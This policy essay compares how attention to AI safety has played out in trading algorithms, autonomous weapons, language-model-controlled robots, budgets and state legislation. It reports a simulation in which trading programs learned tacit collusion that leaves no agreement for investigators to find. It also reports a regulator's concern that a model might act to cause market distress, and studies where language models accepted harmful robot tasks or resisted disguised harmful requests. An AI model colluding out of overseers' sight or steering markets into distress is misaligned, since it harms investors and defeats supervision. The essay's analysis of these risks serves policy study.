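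Since 2015, US exchanges and other core market systems have had to test their technology and tell the SEC immediately about serious failures. The rule doesn't cover brokers such as Knight, and in June 2025 the SEC dropped a 2023 proposal to extend it to the largest brokers. European Union law is stricter with trading firms. Since 2018 it has required them to test their algorithms before using them and to be able to cancel every outstanding order at once. In the United States, people who design trading algorithms for brokers must register with the industry's own regulator and pass an exam, while no exam is required to train a language model.

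These controls reduce the damage from errors but don't prevent it. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but accidentally created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it, and an algorithm sold $1.4 billion of the rest before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million. Trading pauses can also cause problems. US shares and funds had almost 1,300 pauses on 24 August 2015, and some traders thought the pauses were keeping prices distorted.

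Cryptocurrency markets have fewer controls than US share trading, and most exchanges have no equivalent of its trading pauses. On 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China, exchanges' software automatically closed about $19 billion of bets that traders had made with borrowed money. Each forced sale pushed prices down and triggered more forced sales.

### What newer AI could do to markets

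A price limit works the same way whether a human, a simple rule or a neural network chose the order, so existing controls also apply to newer AI. Regulators worry more about behaviour that stays within the limits. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system, warned in April 2025 that many firms might rely on a few similar models and all sell at the same time. It also raised the possibility that a trading model could learn that it makes more money when markets are in distress, and then act to make distress more likely.

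The committee was also concerned that models could manipulate markets or collude without their managers knowing. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which several programs learned to trade by trial and error and could not communicate. The programs learned to avoid trading aggressively, which kept profits high for all of them. In some conditions, a sudden price move, which might mean that one program had started trading aggressively, led the others to do the same for a while, and this retaliation made it unprofitable to start. In other conditions, the programs did not retaliate. They had stopped trying aggressive trades because their early ones happened to turn out badly.

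A simulation can't show that this is happening in real markets, where there are many more traders and conditions keep changing. But it points to a gap in the law. Competition law generally prohibits *agreements* between rivals, and investigators look for emails, calls and meetings. Programs that collude without exchanging messages leave no agreement to find. This is the closest case in finance to a system escaping oversight because it doesn't use language, though the gap arises because the programs don't communicate with each other, and a fluent chatbot could collude that way too.

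In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury for waiting to see what AI would do in finance. It asked for AI-specific stress tests to examine how banks and markets would cope if widely used models failed or all reacted in the same way.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors search for anything that matches a stored profile, such as a tank's shape or a radar's signal, and the weapon attacks what they find. The person doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when or where.

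Most drones in today's wars fall outside this definition. NPR's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that humans still remotely control the AI-assisted weapons used in Ukraine and Gaza. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites campaigners who say armies have already tested or used killer robots in both places. Part of this disagreement is about definitions. In Ukraine, for example, some drone pilots choose a vehicle on a screen, and software steers the drone for the last few hundred metres if jamming cuts the radio link. A human picked the target, but once the link is cut, nobody can call off the strike if a school bus gets in the way.

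Armies have used some autonomous weapons openly for decades, mostly to shoot down missiles that arrive too fast for people to react. The best-documented accidents also come from air defence. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. The Patriot's computer wrongly classified the Tornado as a missile, and the crew trusted it. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the crew that shot down the Navy jet had received an order to ready the launchers and didn't realise that the system would then fire by itself.

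The evidence for the best-known claim of an autonomous attack on people is limited. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, against retreating soldiers the year before. The panel described the weapon as able to attack without a data link to its operator. It didn't establish that the drones were operating that way during the attack, or that they killed anyone. The manufacturer has said that a human operator must choose the target.

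Software that only suggests targets raises a similar problem. In 2024 the magazine +972 reported that Israeli officers had used a program called Lavender to list suspected militants in Gaza, and that some spent about 20 seconds approving each name. The Israeli military disputed this account. Lavender isn't an autonomous weapon, because a human approves each strike, but a person can't check much in 20 seconds.

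Nobody can say how many people autonomous weapons have killed. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) cites a UN finding that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan this year, but that figure covers all drones, and NPR describes humans as still in control. An investigator would need the weapon's records to tell whether a person or a program chose the target, and the army that fired the weapon usually has those records.

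### What the law already requires

The laws of war apply to every weapon, so NPR's report on the November talks was wrong to conclude that weapons able to make life-and-death decisions will "remain unregulated". Attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians and take practical precautions to avoid harming civilians. They must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must not attack soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. States that have joined the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions must also check whether any new weapon would break these rules.

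The laws of war were written for human judgement. A soldier who raises his hands still has the same body heat, uniform and perhaps rifle as before, so a machine may not detect that he is surrendering. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR that commanders remain responsible for the lawful use of force, since nobody can hold a machine accountable. That responsibility may be hard to enforce, because war crimes usually require intent or something close to it, and a commander who sincerely expected a weapon to work may not be guilty of anything when it kills the wrong people.

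The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and the department can change it without asking Congress. The EU's AI Act exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes, whether it is a chatbot or a drone.

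### Twelve years of talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs. A formal group of experts began work in 2017 and agreed on 11 nonbinding guiding principles in 2019. At the convention's 2021 review conference, states couldn't agree to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Decisions under the convention need consensus, so one country can block them.

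Supporters of a treaty then took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution. Its resolutions on autonomous weapons aren't binding, but they show where governments stand.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

Russia voted against all three. The United States supported the first two resolutions and opposed the third, after President Trump had returned to office.

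The next review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. The ICRC had asked for binding rules within a year, with support from the UN secretary-general and Pope Leo. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. The United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favor of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

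*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how that support produced very little. A clear majority had backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday night, the protocol had become an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft still included the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

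Negotiators announced at 4:30 am on Saturday that experts will report back in 2028 on an instrument that may or may not be binding. Løvold, who favours a treaty, argues that Russia and the United States got what they wanted. According to Stanciuc, EU diplomats told Politico that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules. The Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command the month before.

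The ICRC (2026) said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Three days after the talks ended, its president insisted at the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of war beyond human control (Spoljaric, 2026). Countries that agree could still write a treaty without the others. Frustrated governments did this with landmines in the 1990s, and most countries have joined the resulting ban, though the United States, Russia and China have not.

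### Why trading got rules and weapons didn't

The SEC can adopt a rule if three of its five commissioners vote for it, and then send inspectors to check that brokers comply. It did not need Knight Capital's consent to adopt the market access rule. In Geneva, a weapons treaty needs the approval of the states that would have to obey it, and any of them can refuse.

Brokers also had less reason to resist limits than armies do. Knight lost its own money, and a limit that would have prevented the loss would have cost it little as long as competitors had to follow the same rule. An army that gives up autonomous weapons has to trust that its enemies have done so too. That's very hard to check, because a software update could make a remotely controlled drone autonomous without changing how it looks.

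Clear evidence of harm also helped, but it can't be the main explanation. The regulators could reconstruct the 2010 crash second by second and say which safeguard would have helped, while even the basic facts about the Libyan autonomous weapons case are uncertain. Yet in 1995 the same convention banned blinding laser weapons by consensus before any army had used them widely, and landmines had maimed civilians for decades before most countries banned them. Whether powerful states are willing to give up a weapon seems to matter more than how much harm it has already done.

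Fluent language seems to have played little part in drawing attention to autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch published its first major report on killer robots in 2012, an international campaign started the following year, and thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter against autonomous weapons in 2015, all years before ChatGPT. In late 2022, 71% of Britons asked about such weapons were worried. The General Assembly's first resolution on them came a year after ChatGPT, so general alarm about AI may have won it some votes, but it also followed the failed conference of 2021 and the spread of drones in Ukraine. The governments that blocked a treaty certainly hadn't overlooked these weapons, since they were building them.

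Trading fits the fluency claim slightly better, at least for public debate. At a Senate hearing two weeks after the 2010 crash, the CFTC's chairman explained how trading algorithms work without human intervention (Gensler, 2010, *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Senate Committee on Banking*). In a survey cited in *The Flash Crash*, more than 80% of financial advisers to ordinary investors blamed computers and fast trading. People had noticed the machines, but they mostly argued about whether fast traders were cheating everyone else, and hardly anyone called the problem AI safety. If Knight's software had been able to chat, newspapers might well have described its failure as an AI out of control, but the SEC would still have fined Knight for the same missing limits.

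## Robots controlled by language models

A robot controlled by a language model can talk about a kitchen knife and pick it up. If people worry more about this robot than about a silent one, it may be because it speaks, or because the language model lets one machine attempt many tasks that nobody tested in advance.

### How an instruction becomes a movement

In some designs, the language model does not control the motors directly. In SayCan, a method Google researchers published in 2022, the robot has a fixed list of skills, such as "find an apple" and "place the apple". The language model estimates the probability that each skill will help with the task (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, 2024). SayCan multiplies this probability by a separate estimate of how likely it is that the robot could perform the skill at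 that moment.

Suppose someone asks for an apple on the table while the robot's hand is empty. The model might rate "place the apple" at 0.5 and "find an apple" at 0.4, but a robot can't place an apple it isn't holding:

- Place the apple: 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01
- Find an apple: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

The robot looks for an apple, then repeats the calculation for the next step. Neither number measures safety, so if a task required a knife, picking one up beside a toddler could score very well.

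A vision-language-action model produces the movements itself. Perlo and colleagues describe this as next-token prediction, the way a chatbot chooses its next word fragment. In RT-2, a Google DeepMind model from 2023, engineers divided each part of a movement, such as the hand's shift to the left or right, into 256 steps and gave each step its own token. If the steps cover 10 centimetres, each is about 0.4 millimetres. Given a camera image and an instruction, the model outputs a short string of tokens, which software converts into a new position for the hand. After the robot moves, the camera takes another picture and the cycle repeats. Many newer models output a smooth series of movements instead of tokens.

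These models learn mostly by imitation. A person controls the robot remotely through a task hundreds of times, and engineers train a model on the recordings, according to the Scientific American interview *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. The company Physical Intelligence taught robots to insert keys and spread peanut butter using cameras alone, without force sensors. A robot that has no way of sensing resistance may not detect how hard it is pressing on someone. The force-limited robots that work beside people in factories depend on detecting that pressure.

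A general-purpose language model can also control a robot as a programmer would, by writing code that sends commands and then looking at the result. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that models mostly failed when they drove a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained.

*Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, points out that such models are also slow. If a model takes two seconds to choose its next command and the robot's hand is moving at 0.5 metres per second, the hand travels a metre before the model can react to a child stepping in front of it, so a faster system has to prevent the collision.

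### Safety without a fixed task

The list of tasks that engineers use to design a robot cell becomes unmanageable if the robot puts together its own sequence of actions for each request. A robot with 20 skills that performs ten of them in a row has

20¹⁰ ≈ 10 trillion possible sequences.

Testing each skill separately isn't enough, because carrying a pan is much more dangerous after the robot has filled it with boiling oil. A vision-language-action model may not have a list of skills to test.

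Fences and interlocks have other limits here. A household robot is useful only if it can work near people, and cutting the power to a machine on two legs can make it fall. If a 70 kg humanoid's centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, the fall releases

70 × 9.8 × 0.8 ≈ 550 joules,

nearly three times the energy of the 100 kg robot link moving at 2 metres per second. A fence can still protect people from a humanoid that does one job at one station, because the problem comes from the open-ended work and not from the robot's shape.

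Engineers can also filter the model's commands before they reach the motors. Perlo and colleagues mention one such tool, the control barrier function, which keeps a machine within limits that engineers have defined as safe. A simple version slows the robot as it nears a person:

maximum approach speed = *k* × (distance − minimum distance)

If *k* is 1 per second and the minimum distance is 0.4 metres, the robot may approach at 0.6 metres per second from a metre away, but at only 0.1 metres per second from half a metre away. The limit holds whatever commands the language model gives. However, the filter needs data on the person's position, and it can't detect that the cup in the robot's hand contains boiling water. Detecting that requires some understanding of the scene, which a language model may be able to provide.

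### What the robots could do by late 2026

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a vision-language-action model, on 10 November 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable model of this kind. Google DeepMind tested it with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes Apollo 2 humanoids picking loose metal brackets out of bins and putting them into the right containers. Another model kept track of the overall job, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands.

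The robots succeeded 96% of the time, but the companies call the trial a proof of concept. They didn't disclose how many attempts the robots made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line ran, according to the Chinese-language report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026). If success means placing one bracket correctly, a robot would complete a set of ten without a mistake only about 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰). The 96% figure also doesn't measure safety, since a dropped bracket and a blow to a worker's head would each count as one failure.

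General-purpose language models have quickly become better at controlling robots. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), nine models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practiced each of ten tasks five times and could keep the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts at each task, each in a new room with different lighting and details. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

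Astra was perfect at playing melodies on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But across 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. Being able to work out the right answer evidently doesn't give a model the dexterity to handle dishes or laundry.

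Results were similar in tests on real machines. The robotics company XDOF had language models control a two-armed robot through 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), another Chinese report, gives Astra's success rate as 41.2%, or about 198 of 480 attempts. The previous version had succeeded in 19.6% two months earlier. Astra also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

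Two general-purpose language models now rank above every robot-specific model on an index kept by the robot-testing company Playground. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best system could reliably complete 43% of the tasks in five long-running benchmarks, up from 25% three months earlier. Playground counts a task as reliably completed if the system succeeds at least 80% of the time. That threshold is useful for measuring progress, but it is a low standard for a robot that could scald someone by spilling a hot drink.

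These results complicate the complaint that people watch chatbots and ignore robots. The same models that answer questions and write code increasingly control robots, so laws on frontier models already cover part of the robot. But lawmakers wrote those laws to address catastrophes, which don't include injuries such as a crushed hand.

### Few robots and few recorded injuries

The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, most of them made in China. Many went to laboratories, schools and shows instead of doing regular work. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, reports that Chinese factories installed 295,045 conventional industrial robots in 2024, 54% of the world total. The world total was therefore about 546,000, or 42 for every humanoid shipped in 2025. The shipment figures don't show which humanoids used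 a language model, and Liu calls the data on robots with general-purpose models "thin".

A lawsuit against the American company Figure AI contains some of the most specific allegations about humanoid safety. Robert Gruendel, who had led its product safety work, sued in November 2025. He claimed that Figure had fired him for warning that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also said that a malfunctioning robot had gashed a steel refrigerator door while an employee stood nearby. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. The suit concerns a dismissal and the risk of injury, so it isn't evidence that a humanoid has hurt anyone.

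Videos of humanoid robots losing control have also spread. In one from a Chinese festival in February 2025, a Unitree robot lurched towards spectators behind a barrier before staff pulled it back. Such videos rarely show whether the cause was a learned model, a balance controller or a person with a remote control.

Perlo and colleagues cite reports that injuries rose at industrial sites after companies introduced AI-controlled robots. The robots could have hit people, or workers could have hurt themselves straining to keep up with the robots, and only the first would be direct harm. US injury records still had no code for robots of any kind in 2023, so they are unlikely to identify the few accidents that involve humanoids.

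Even perfect records would show little at this stage about how dangerous humanoid robots are. Conventional robots in the United States caused roughly 8 to 16 deaths per million robot-years. At that rate, 13,000 humanoids would cause an average of 0.1 to 0.2 deaths over a full year of work. A year with no deaths would therefore be likely even if humanoids were several times as dangerous as conventional robots.

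### Testing what a robot should refuse

Because there are so few accidents to study, researchers test what models decide in imaginary situations. Azeem and colleagues asked several language models to decide how robots should treat people, including what facial expression to show, how close to stand and whom to help. The models labelled people described as "gypsy" or "mute" untrustworthy, but not people described as "european" or "able-bodied".

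The researchers also asked the models whether a robot should carry out various harmful tasks. Models accepted tasks that included sexual predation and taking away someone's mobility aid. All the models failed the tests. The study examined written answers, so it doesn't show that a robot could have completed the tasks, and newer models might answer differently. But the mobility-aid case shows why physical context matters. Moving a walking frame across a room takes little force and might be helpful tidying, unless its owner is sitting next to it and can't get up without it.

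Pierre Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried giving robots written rules. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduces ASIMOV, a set of tests named after Isaac Asimov, whose stories explored how simple laws for robots could conflict. The researchers generated dangerous situations from hospital injury reports and images of real places. They then had a model classify actions as desirable or undesirable, with or without a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language.

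People wrote some of the constitutions and models wrote others. The researchers also had models look for situations in which a rule gave the wrong answer, then amend it. For instance, a rule against touching people would stop a robot from helping someone who had fallen. With the best model-generated constitution, judgements matched people's 84.3% of the time, more often than with human-written rules or no rules. People would still disagree with about one judgement in six, although some of those disagreements may be over harmless matters.

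*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* describes the next version of the tests, which focused more on the robot's body. In one part, a model had to estimate how likely an accident was to injure someone and how badly. In another, it was told that its arm could carry no more than 10 kg and had to choose objects in a picture without exceeding that limit. A third part used videos in which a safe scene became dangerous, to test whether the model recognised the risk. The researchers also trained models to reason about a robot's physical limits before answering, which made them better at staying within those limits.

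*A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) concludes from this work that models need specific training to understand physical safety, and that making them larger isn't enough. The results are from September 2025, so they don't show what today's much stronger models understand. But they suggest that developers shouldn't assume a model that is safe as a chatbot will also be safe in a robot.

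### From safe answers to safe movement

Safety training in text partly carries over to robots. A model that has learned to refuse to help with an assault can also refuse to make a robot commit one. Google DeepMind's latest tests support this, using hundreds of harmful requests for robots disguised as ordinary ones. According to 凤凰网科技, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of these requests, compared with 82% for the earlier Gemini Robotics ER 2. Perlo and colleagues nonetheless warn that safeguards inherited from chatbots can fail on robots.

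A robot that refuses harmful requests can still cause accidents while carrying out harmless ones. Perlo and colleagues give the example of a robot that is asked for a glass of milk and puts it on a sloping table. A robot might also choose the right table but hit a child with its elbow on the way. A model could describe the first mistake and correct it in words. The second may involve only motor commands, and training a model to write safer sentences gives it no practice at controlling a robot's movements.

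The 99.5% score is also Argon's, not that of Gemini Robotics 2.5, the model that moved the arms at Mercedes-Benz. Gasgoo reports that the newer robot model is safer around people and obstacles but gives no figure. The tests by Azeem and colleagues and Google DeepMind's ASIMOV tests likewise mainly test what models understand and decide. None of the results described here measures how hard or how often a robot hits someone.

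Roboticists have studied collisions for decades, and XDOF's staff recorded collisions and failed grasps as well as successes. The weakness is in combining this work on actions with the work on language. A collision filter can't recognise boiling water, and a model that can may be too slow to stop the arm. A convincing test would have to run the language model, the movement model, the filter and the robot together, in situations the developer hadn't chosen.

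This pattern fits the ease-of-study explanation well. Researchers can put thousands of written questions to a model in an afternoon, while XDOF needed six robot stations to run 480 trials in a day. The pattern also gives some support to the fluency claim, since many AI safety researchers turned to robots only after language models began to control them. But those models also made robots more general, and there is no good example of an equally general robot without language for comparison.

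### A policy vacuum or a patchwork?

Perlo and colleagues compared the risks of embodied AI with existing policy in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. The strongest rules they found covered physical safety, mostly for cars, drones and industrial machines. The table shows some of these rules and why they are hard to extend.

| Place | Existing or proposed rule | Difficulty with general-purpose robots |
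|---|---|---|
| United States | Proposed programme under which makers of driverless cars would share details of their development and operation | No obvious regulator for other kinds of robot |
| European Union | Machinery law that confines a machine to its defined task and movement space | A robot may enter homes and schools and take on tasks that nobody defined |
| United Kingdom | 2024 law that makes a company legally responsible while a car drives itself | Care and teaching robots have no similar body of law to build on |

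Perlo and colleagues want governments to require safety tests and certification before these robots reach the public. They doubt that laboratories that usually test locks and materials could assess a robot that learns. They also want clearer rules on monitoring robots after sale. EU machinery law requires companies to keep safety records for a year, while the AI Act requires at least six months. A company can satisfy both by keeping the records for a year, though Perlo and colleagues call the requirements contradictory.

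They found a serious lack of policy on job losses, inequality, concentration of power and emotional attachment to machines, whether the machines were conventional robots, driverless cars or virtual agents such as chatbots. Virtual agents had no better rules on these issues despite their ability to converse. California has since regulated companion chatbots, and its definition might also cover a robot that acts as a companion. If so, the state would have specific rules for what the robot says to a teenager, while general product law would cover its physical safety, including how hard it grips.

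Perlo and colleagues describe an "alarming policy vacuum" on the safety of embodied AI. Liu disagrees with that kind of description. He argues that rules exist but are fragmented, with separate ones for machine hazards, AI systems, employment and competition. His worry is "governance lag", the delay between a change in how companies use these robots and a response that can deal with the consequences. He divides it into three:

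- Observational lag is the time before reliable information shows where robots are working and what they have changed.
- Institutional lag is the time authorities then take to respond.
- Distributive lag is the time before help reaches the workers or regions that lose out.

Liu says the lag ends only with a substantial response, such as changing an enforceable duty, opening a formal review or paying for help. A public statement or early consultation isn't enough. This test is stricter than counting speeches or summits, and it gives researchers something to measure. By the same standard, the lack of US injury codes for robots is an observational lag of more than 40 years.

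Liu's account is more accurate than the description of a vacuum, since Perlo and colleagues themselves list many laws that apply. But he is mainly concerned with work and economic power. For example, warehouse robots might take over the carrying while workers keep their jobs, so employment figures would stay the same. His proposals for reporting where companies use robots would also help with safety, because nobody can calculate an injury rate without knowing how many robots are in use. The reports would also need to include injuries and near misses.

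### Standards for machines that balance

The main industrial standard, ISO 10218, was written for robots that stay standing when they stop. Perlo and colleagues also point to ISO 13482, which covers service robots and issues such as unreliable sensors. In 2025 an ISO group was drafting ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance, including legged ones. This standard has to define a safe stop for a machine that may need power to avoid falling on someone. It could require the robot to crouch before switching off, but crouching takes time and might trap a person underneath.

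A robot's balance is easier to standardise than its judgement, because engineers can push the robot with a known force and see whether it falls. A balance standard wouldn't cover decisions such as whether to pick up a knife, and experts haven't agreed on an equivalent test for good judgement in a stranger's kitchen.

China published a national standard system for humanoids and embodied AI in 2026, with safety and ethics as one of six priority areas. It is a plan for developing standards, so it doesn't impose binding duties by itself. Liu considers it early official recognition of the field but notes that it doesn't set up regular reporting on where the robots are used or how they affect workers. The system could still have great influence abroad, because Chinese companies make most humanoids and tend to follow their home market's standards.

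### Does existing law make new rules unnecessary?

One argument that the concern is premature is that few of these robots are in use and none is exempt from ordinary law. US workplace safety law already covers humanoids, and the EU's Machinery Regulation soon will. From 9 December 2026, revised EU product liability rules also treat software, including AI, as a product, so someone injured by a defect in it can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless.

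This is a good answer to the claim that robots are unregulated. It is most convincing for factories, where employers control access and inspectors can visit, and less convincing for homes. 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household humanoid in October 2025, and a family that buys one has no safety manager or lockout procedure. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall of a dangerous household product, but it doesn't approve most products before sale.

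Compensation may also be hard to get when several companies contributed to an accident. One might have supplied the language model, another the robot and a third the software that connects them, while the user gave the instruction. Liu points out that the company controlling the model can be far removed from where the harm happens. An update to that model could change overnight how thousands of robots behave, including robots that passed their safety tests with the earlier version.

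The small number of robots is a reason not to panic, and it also makes it easier now to collect data and agree on tests. New laws are slow by comparison. The European Commission proposed the Machinery Regulation in April 2021, almost six years before most of it applies, whereas Astra's success rate on XDOF's robot doubled in two months.

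## Money, staff, laws and news coverage compared with recorded harm

Budgets, bill counts and accident records exist for chatbots, cars and robots, so they allow a direct comparison of how much attention each gets. But they need careful reading, because most of a car regulator's budget pays for things other than AI, and a bill about driverless cars may be meant to put more of them on the road.

### Budgets and staff

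The United Kingdom and the United States each have a government body that works only on advanced AI. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models before their release, advises policymakers and has more than £15 million for research grants. Its US counterpart has had three names since 2023 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), about an eighth of the British institute's budget, which would be roughly $80 million. The think tank IFP puts the US centre's budget at about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million government loan.

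The agencies that oversee US roads and workplaces are much bigger.

| Body | Money per year | How much of its work concerns AI |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million | All of it |
| US centre (CAISSI) | $10 million, or $15 million with the loan | All of it |
| NHTSA (vehicles) | About $1.6 billion | A small part, which the total doesn't separate |
| OSHA (workplaces) | About $630 million | Very little |

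NHTSA's budget is about 160 times what Congress gives the US centre, but most of it is unrelated to automated driving. In 2025 the agency passed 60.7% of its spending to state and local governments, according to USAFacts, and it also handles crash tests, equipment standards and fuel economy. Still, spending only 0.6% of the budget on automated driving would match the centre's entire appropriation.

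OSHA and the states that run their own programmes have about 1,800 inspectors between them. In Layne's count, robots caused about 1.6 of the roughly 5,000 deaths from work injuries each year. If inspectors divided their time according to deaths, robots would get

1,800 × 1.6 ÷ 5,000 ≈ 0.6 of an inspector.

A shortage of robot specialists at OSHA therefore isn't good evidence of neglect, at least for the robots that factories have used so far.

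The US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, has lost staff during the boom in language models. The Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026) cites reports that the agency had 554 active employees in January 2026, down from a peak of 790 in 2024, a fall of 30%. Other counts differ slightly, probably because they define employees differently. A budget document that Fortune cited in February 2025 gives 675 for fiscal 2023 and 805 for fiscal 2024. USAFacts gives 545 for May 2026, which is 7.9% fewer than in 2012, when there were hardly any self-driving cars.

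These losses appear to come from the Trump administration's general cuts to the federal workforce, not from attention to chatbots. By July 2025 the whole Transportation Department had shrunk from nearly 57,000 employees to 52,862, Claims Journal reported. But the timing is bad for road safety, because NHTSA had completed only 38 of the 57 rules that Congress ordered in three laws between 2012 and 2021, and it now plans to write its first driving test for automated cars with a smaller staff.

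The clearest trade-off between AI and other fields is in the administration's budget request for 2027. It would raise the US centre's budget to $27 million and add 34 posts for AI work, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). Within the same programme, it would cut quantum technology by $28 million and biotechnology by $19 million. These cuts are not to work on robots or cars. IFP thinks the centre would need at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it.

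Funding is also a poor measure of an agency's power. The US centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, and companies can choose whether to cooperate with it. NHTSA, by contrast, publishes its crash test results and can order a recall.

Private spending is harder to compare because developers rarely say how much they spend on safety, and the Physical AI Safety Institute stands to benefit from its very low estimate for robots. A better estimate would take all the grants from the main funders of AI safety, add safety staff at the large developers, and sort both by whether the systems under study produce text, movement, trades or something else.

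### What state legislators propose

Counts of state bills are some of the best evidence that AI safety attention follows fluent language. Brennen (2026) found in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* that companion chatbots were the most active area of state AI law that year.

| Subject | Bills introduced | Enacted | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots | More than 100 | 14 | 2026, to 1 July |
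| Safety of frontier models | A handful | One full framework, in Illinois | 2026 |
| Driverless vehicles | 67, in 25 states | No total available | 2025, to August |
| Weapons on robots | A few, in Massachusetts, California and New York | None by 20 July 2026 | Since 2023 |

Other counts of chatbot bills are similar. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* counts close to 100 in 34 states, and Student Privacy Compass counts nearly 100. Engine describes the Illinois frontier AI law as the country's third, after California's and New York's, and the first to require outside audits, a requirement that starts in 2028.

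The figure for driverless vehicles comes from Route Fifty's *With more self-driving cars on the road, states put more rules* (2025), which used a legislative database. It covers a different year, so the gap between 67 and 100 may not mean much. An annual count also misses older laws, such as Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars, the first passed by any state. A state that already has a permit system has less reason to introduce another bill.

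Many of the driverless-car bills would also have loosened the law. Pluribus News' *Teamsters pump the brakes on autonomous vehicle bills* reports that the Teamsters union helped defeat bills in six states that would have allowed driverless vehicles. Other proposals are strict, such as a New Jersey bill that would effectively ban Tesla's robotaxis by requiring at least two kinds of sensor besides cameras, according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026). A simple count of bills would include both kinds equally as safety attention.

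The number of AI laws also depends on the definition used. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 1,208 AI-related bills in 2025, of which 144 became law, while Brennen's centre at New York University counts 159 laws for the same year. According to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, MultiState includes legislation on driverless vehicles and facial recognition. MultiState found that 27 of the new laws imposed no requirements, including one that allowed tests of autonomous vehicles in Connecticut.

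The 14 chatbot laws are 13% of the 109 AI laws Brennen counted in the first half of 2026. Many of the rest concern software that doesn't hold conversations. At least six restrict how health insurers use AI, and others limit programs that adjust prices. These are the kind of unglamorous algorithms Toh thought legislators were ignoring, although Brennen also reports that broad laws against algorithmic discrimination have nearly collapsed.

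Federal politics also pushed states towards regulating chatbots. President Trump's order of December 2025 threatened state AI laws but spared those on child safety, so legislators who wanted to regulate AI without federal opposition had a good reason to choose companion chatbots. Children's deaths had already made the subject urgent for both parties. Eight of the 14 states with new chatbot laws had Republican governments and six had Democratic ones.

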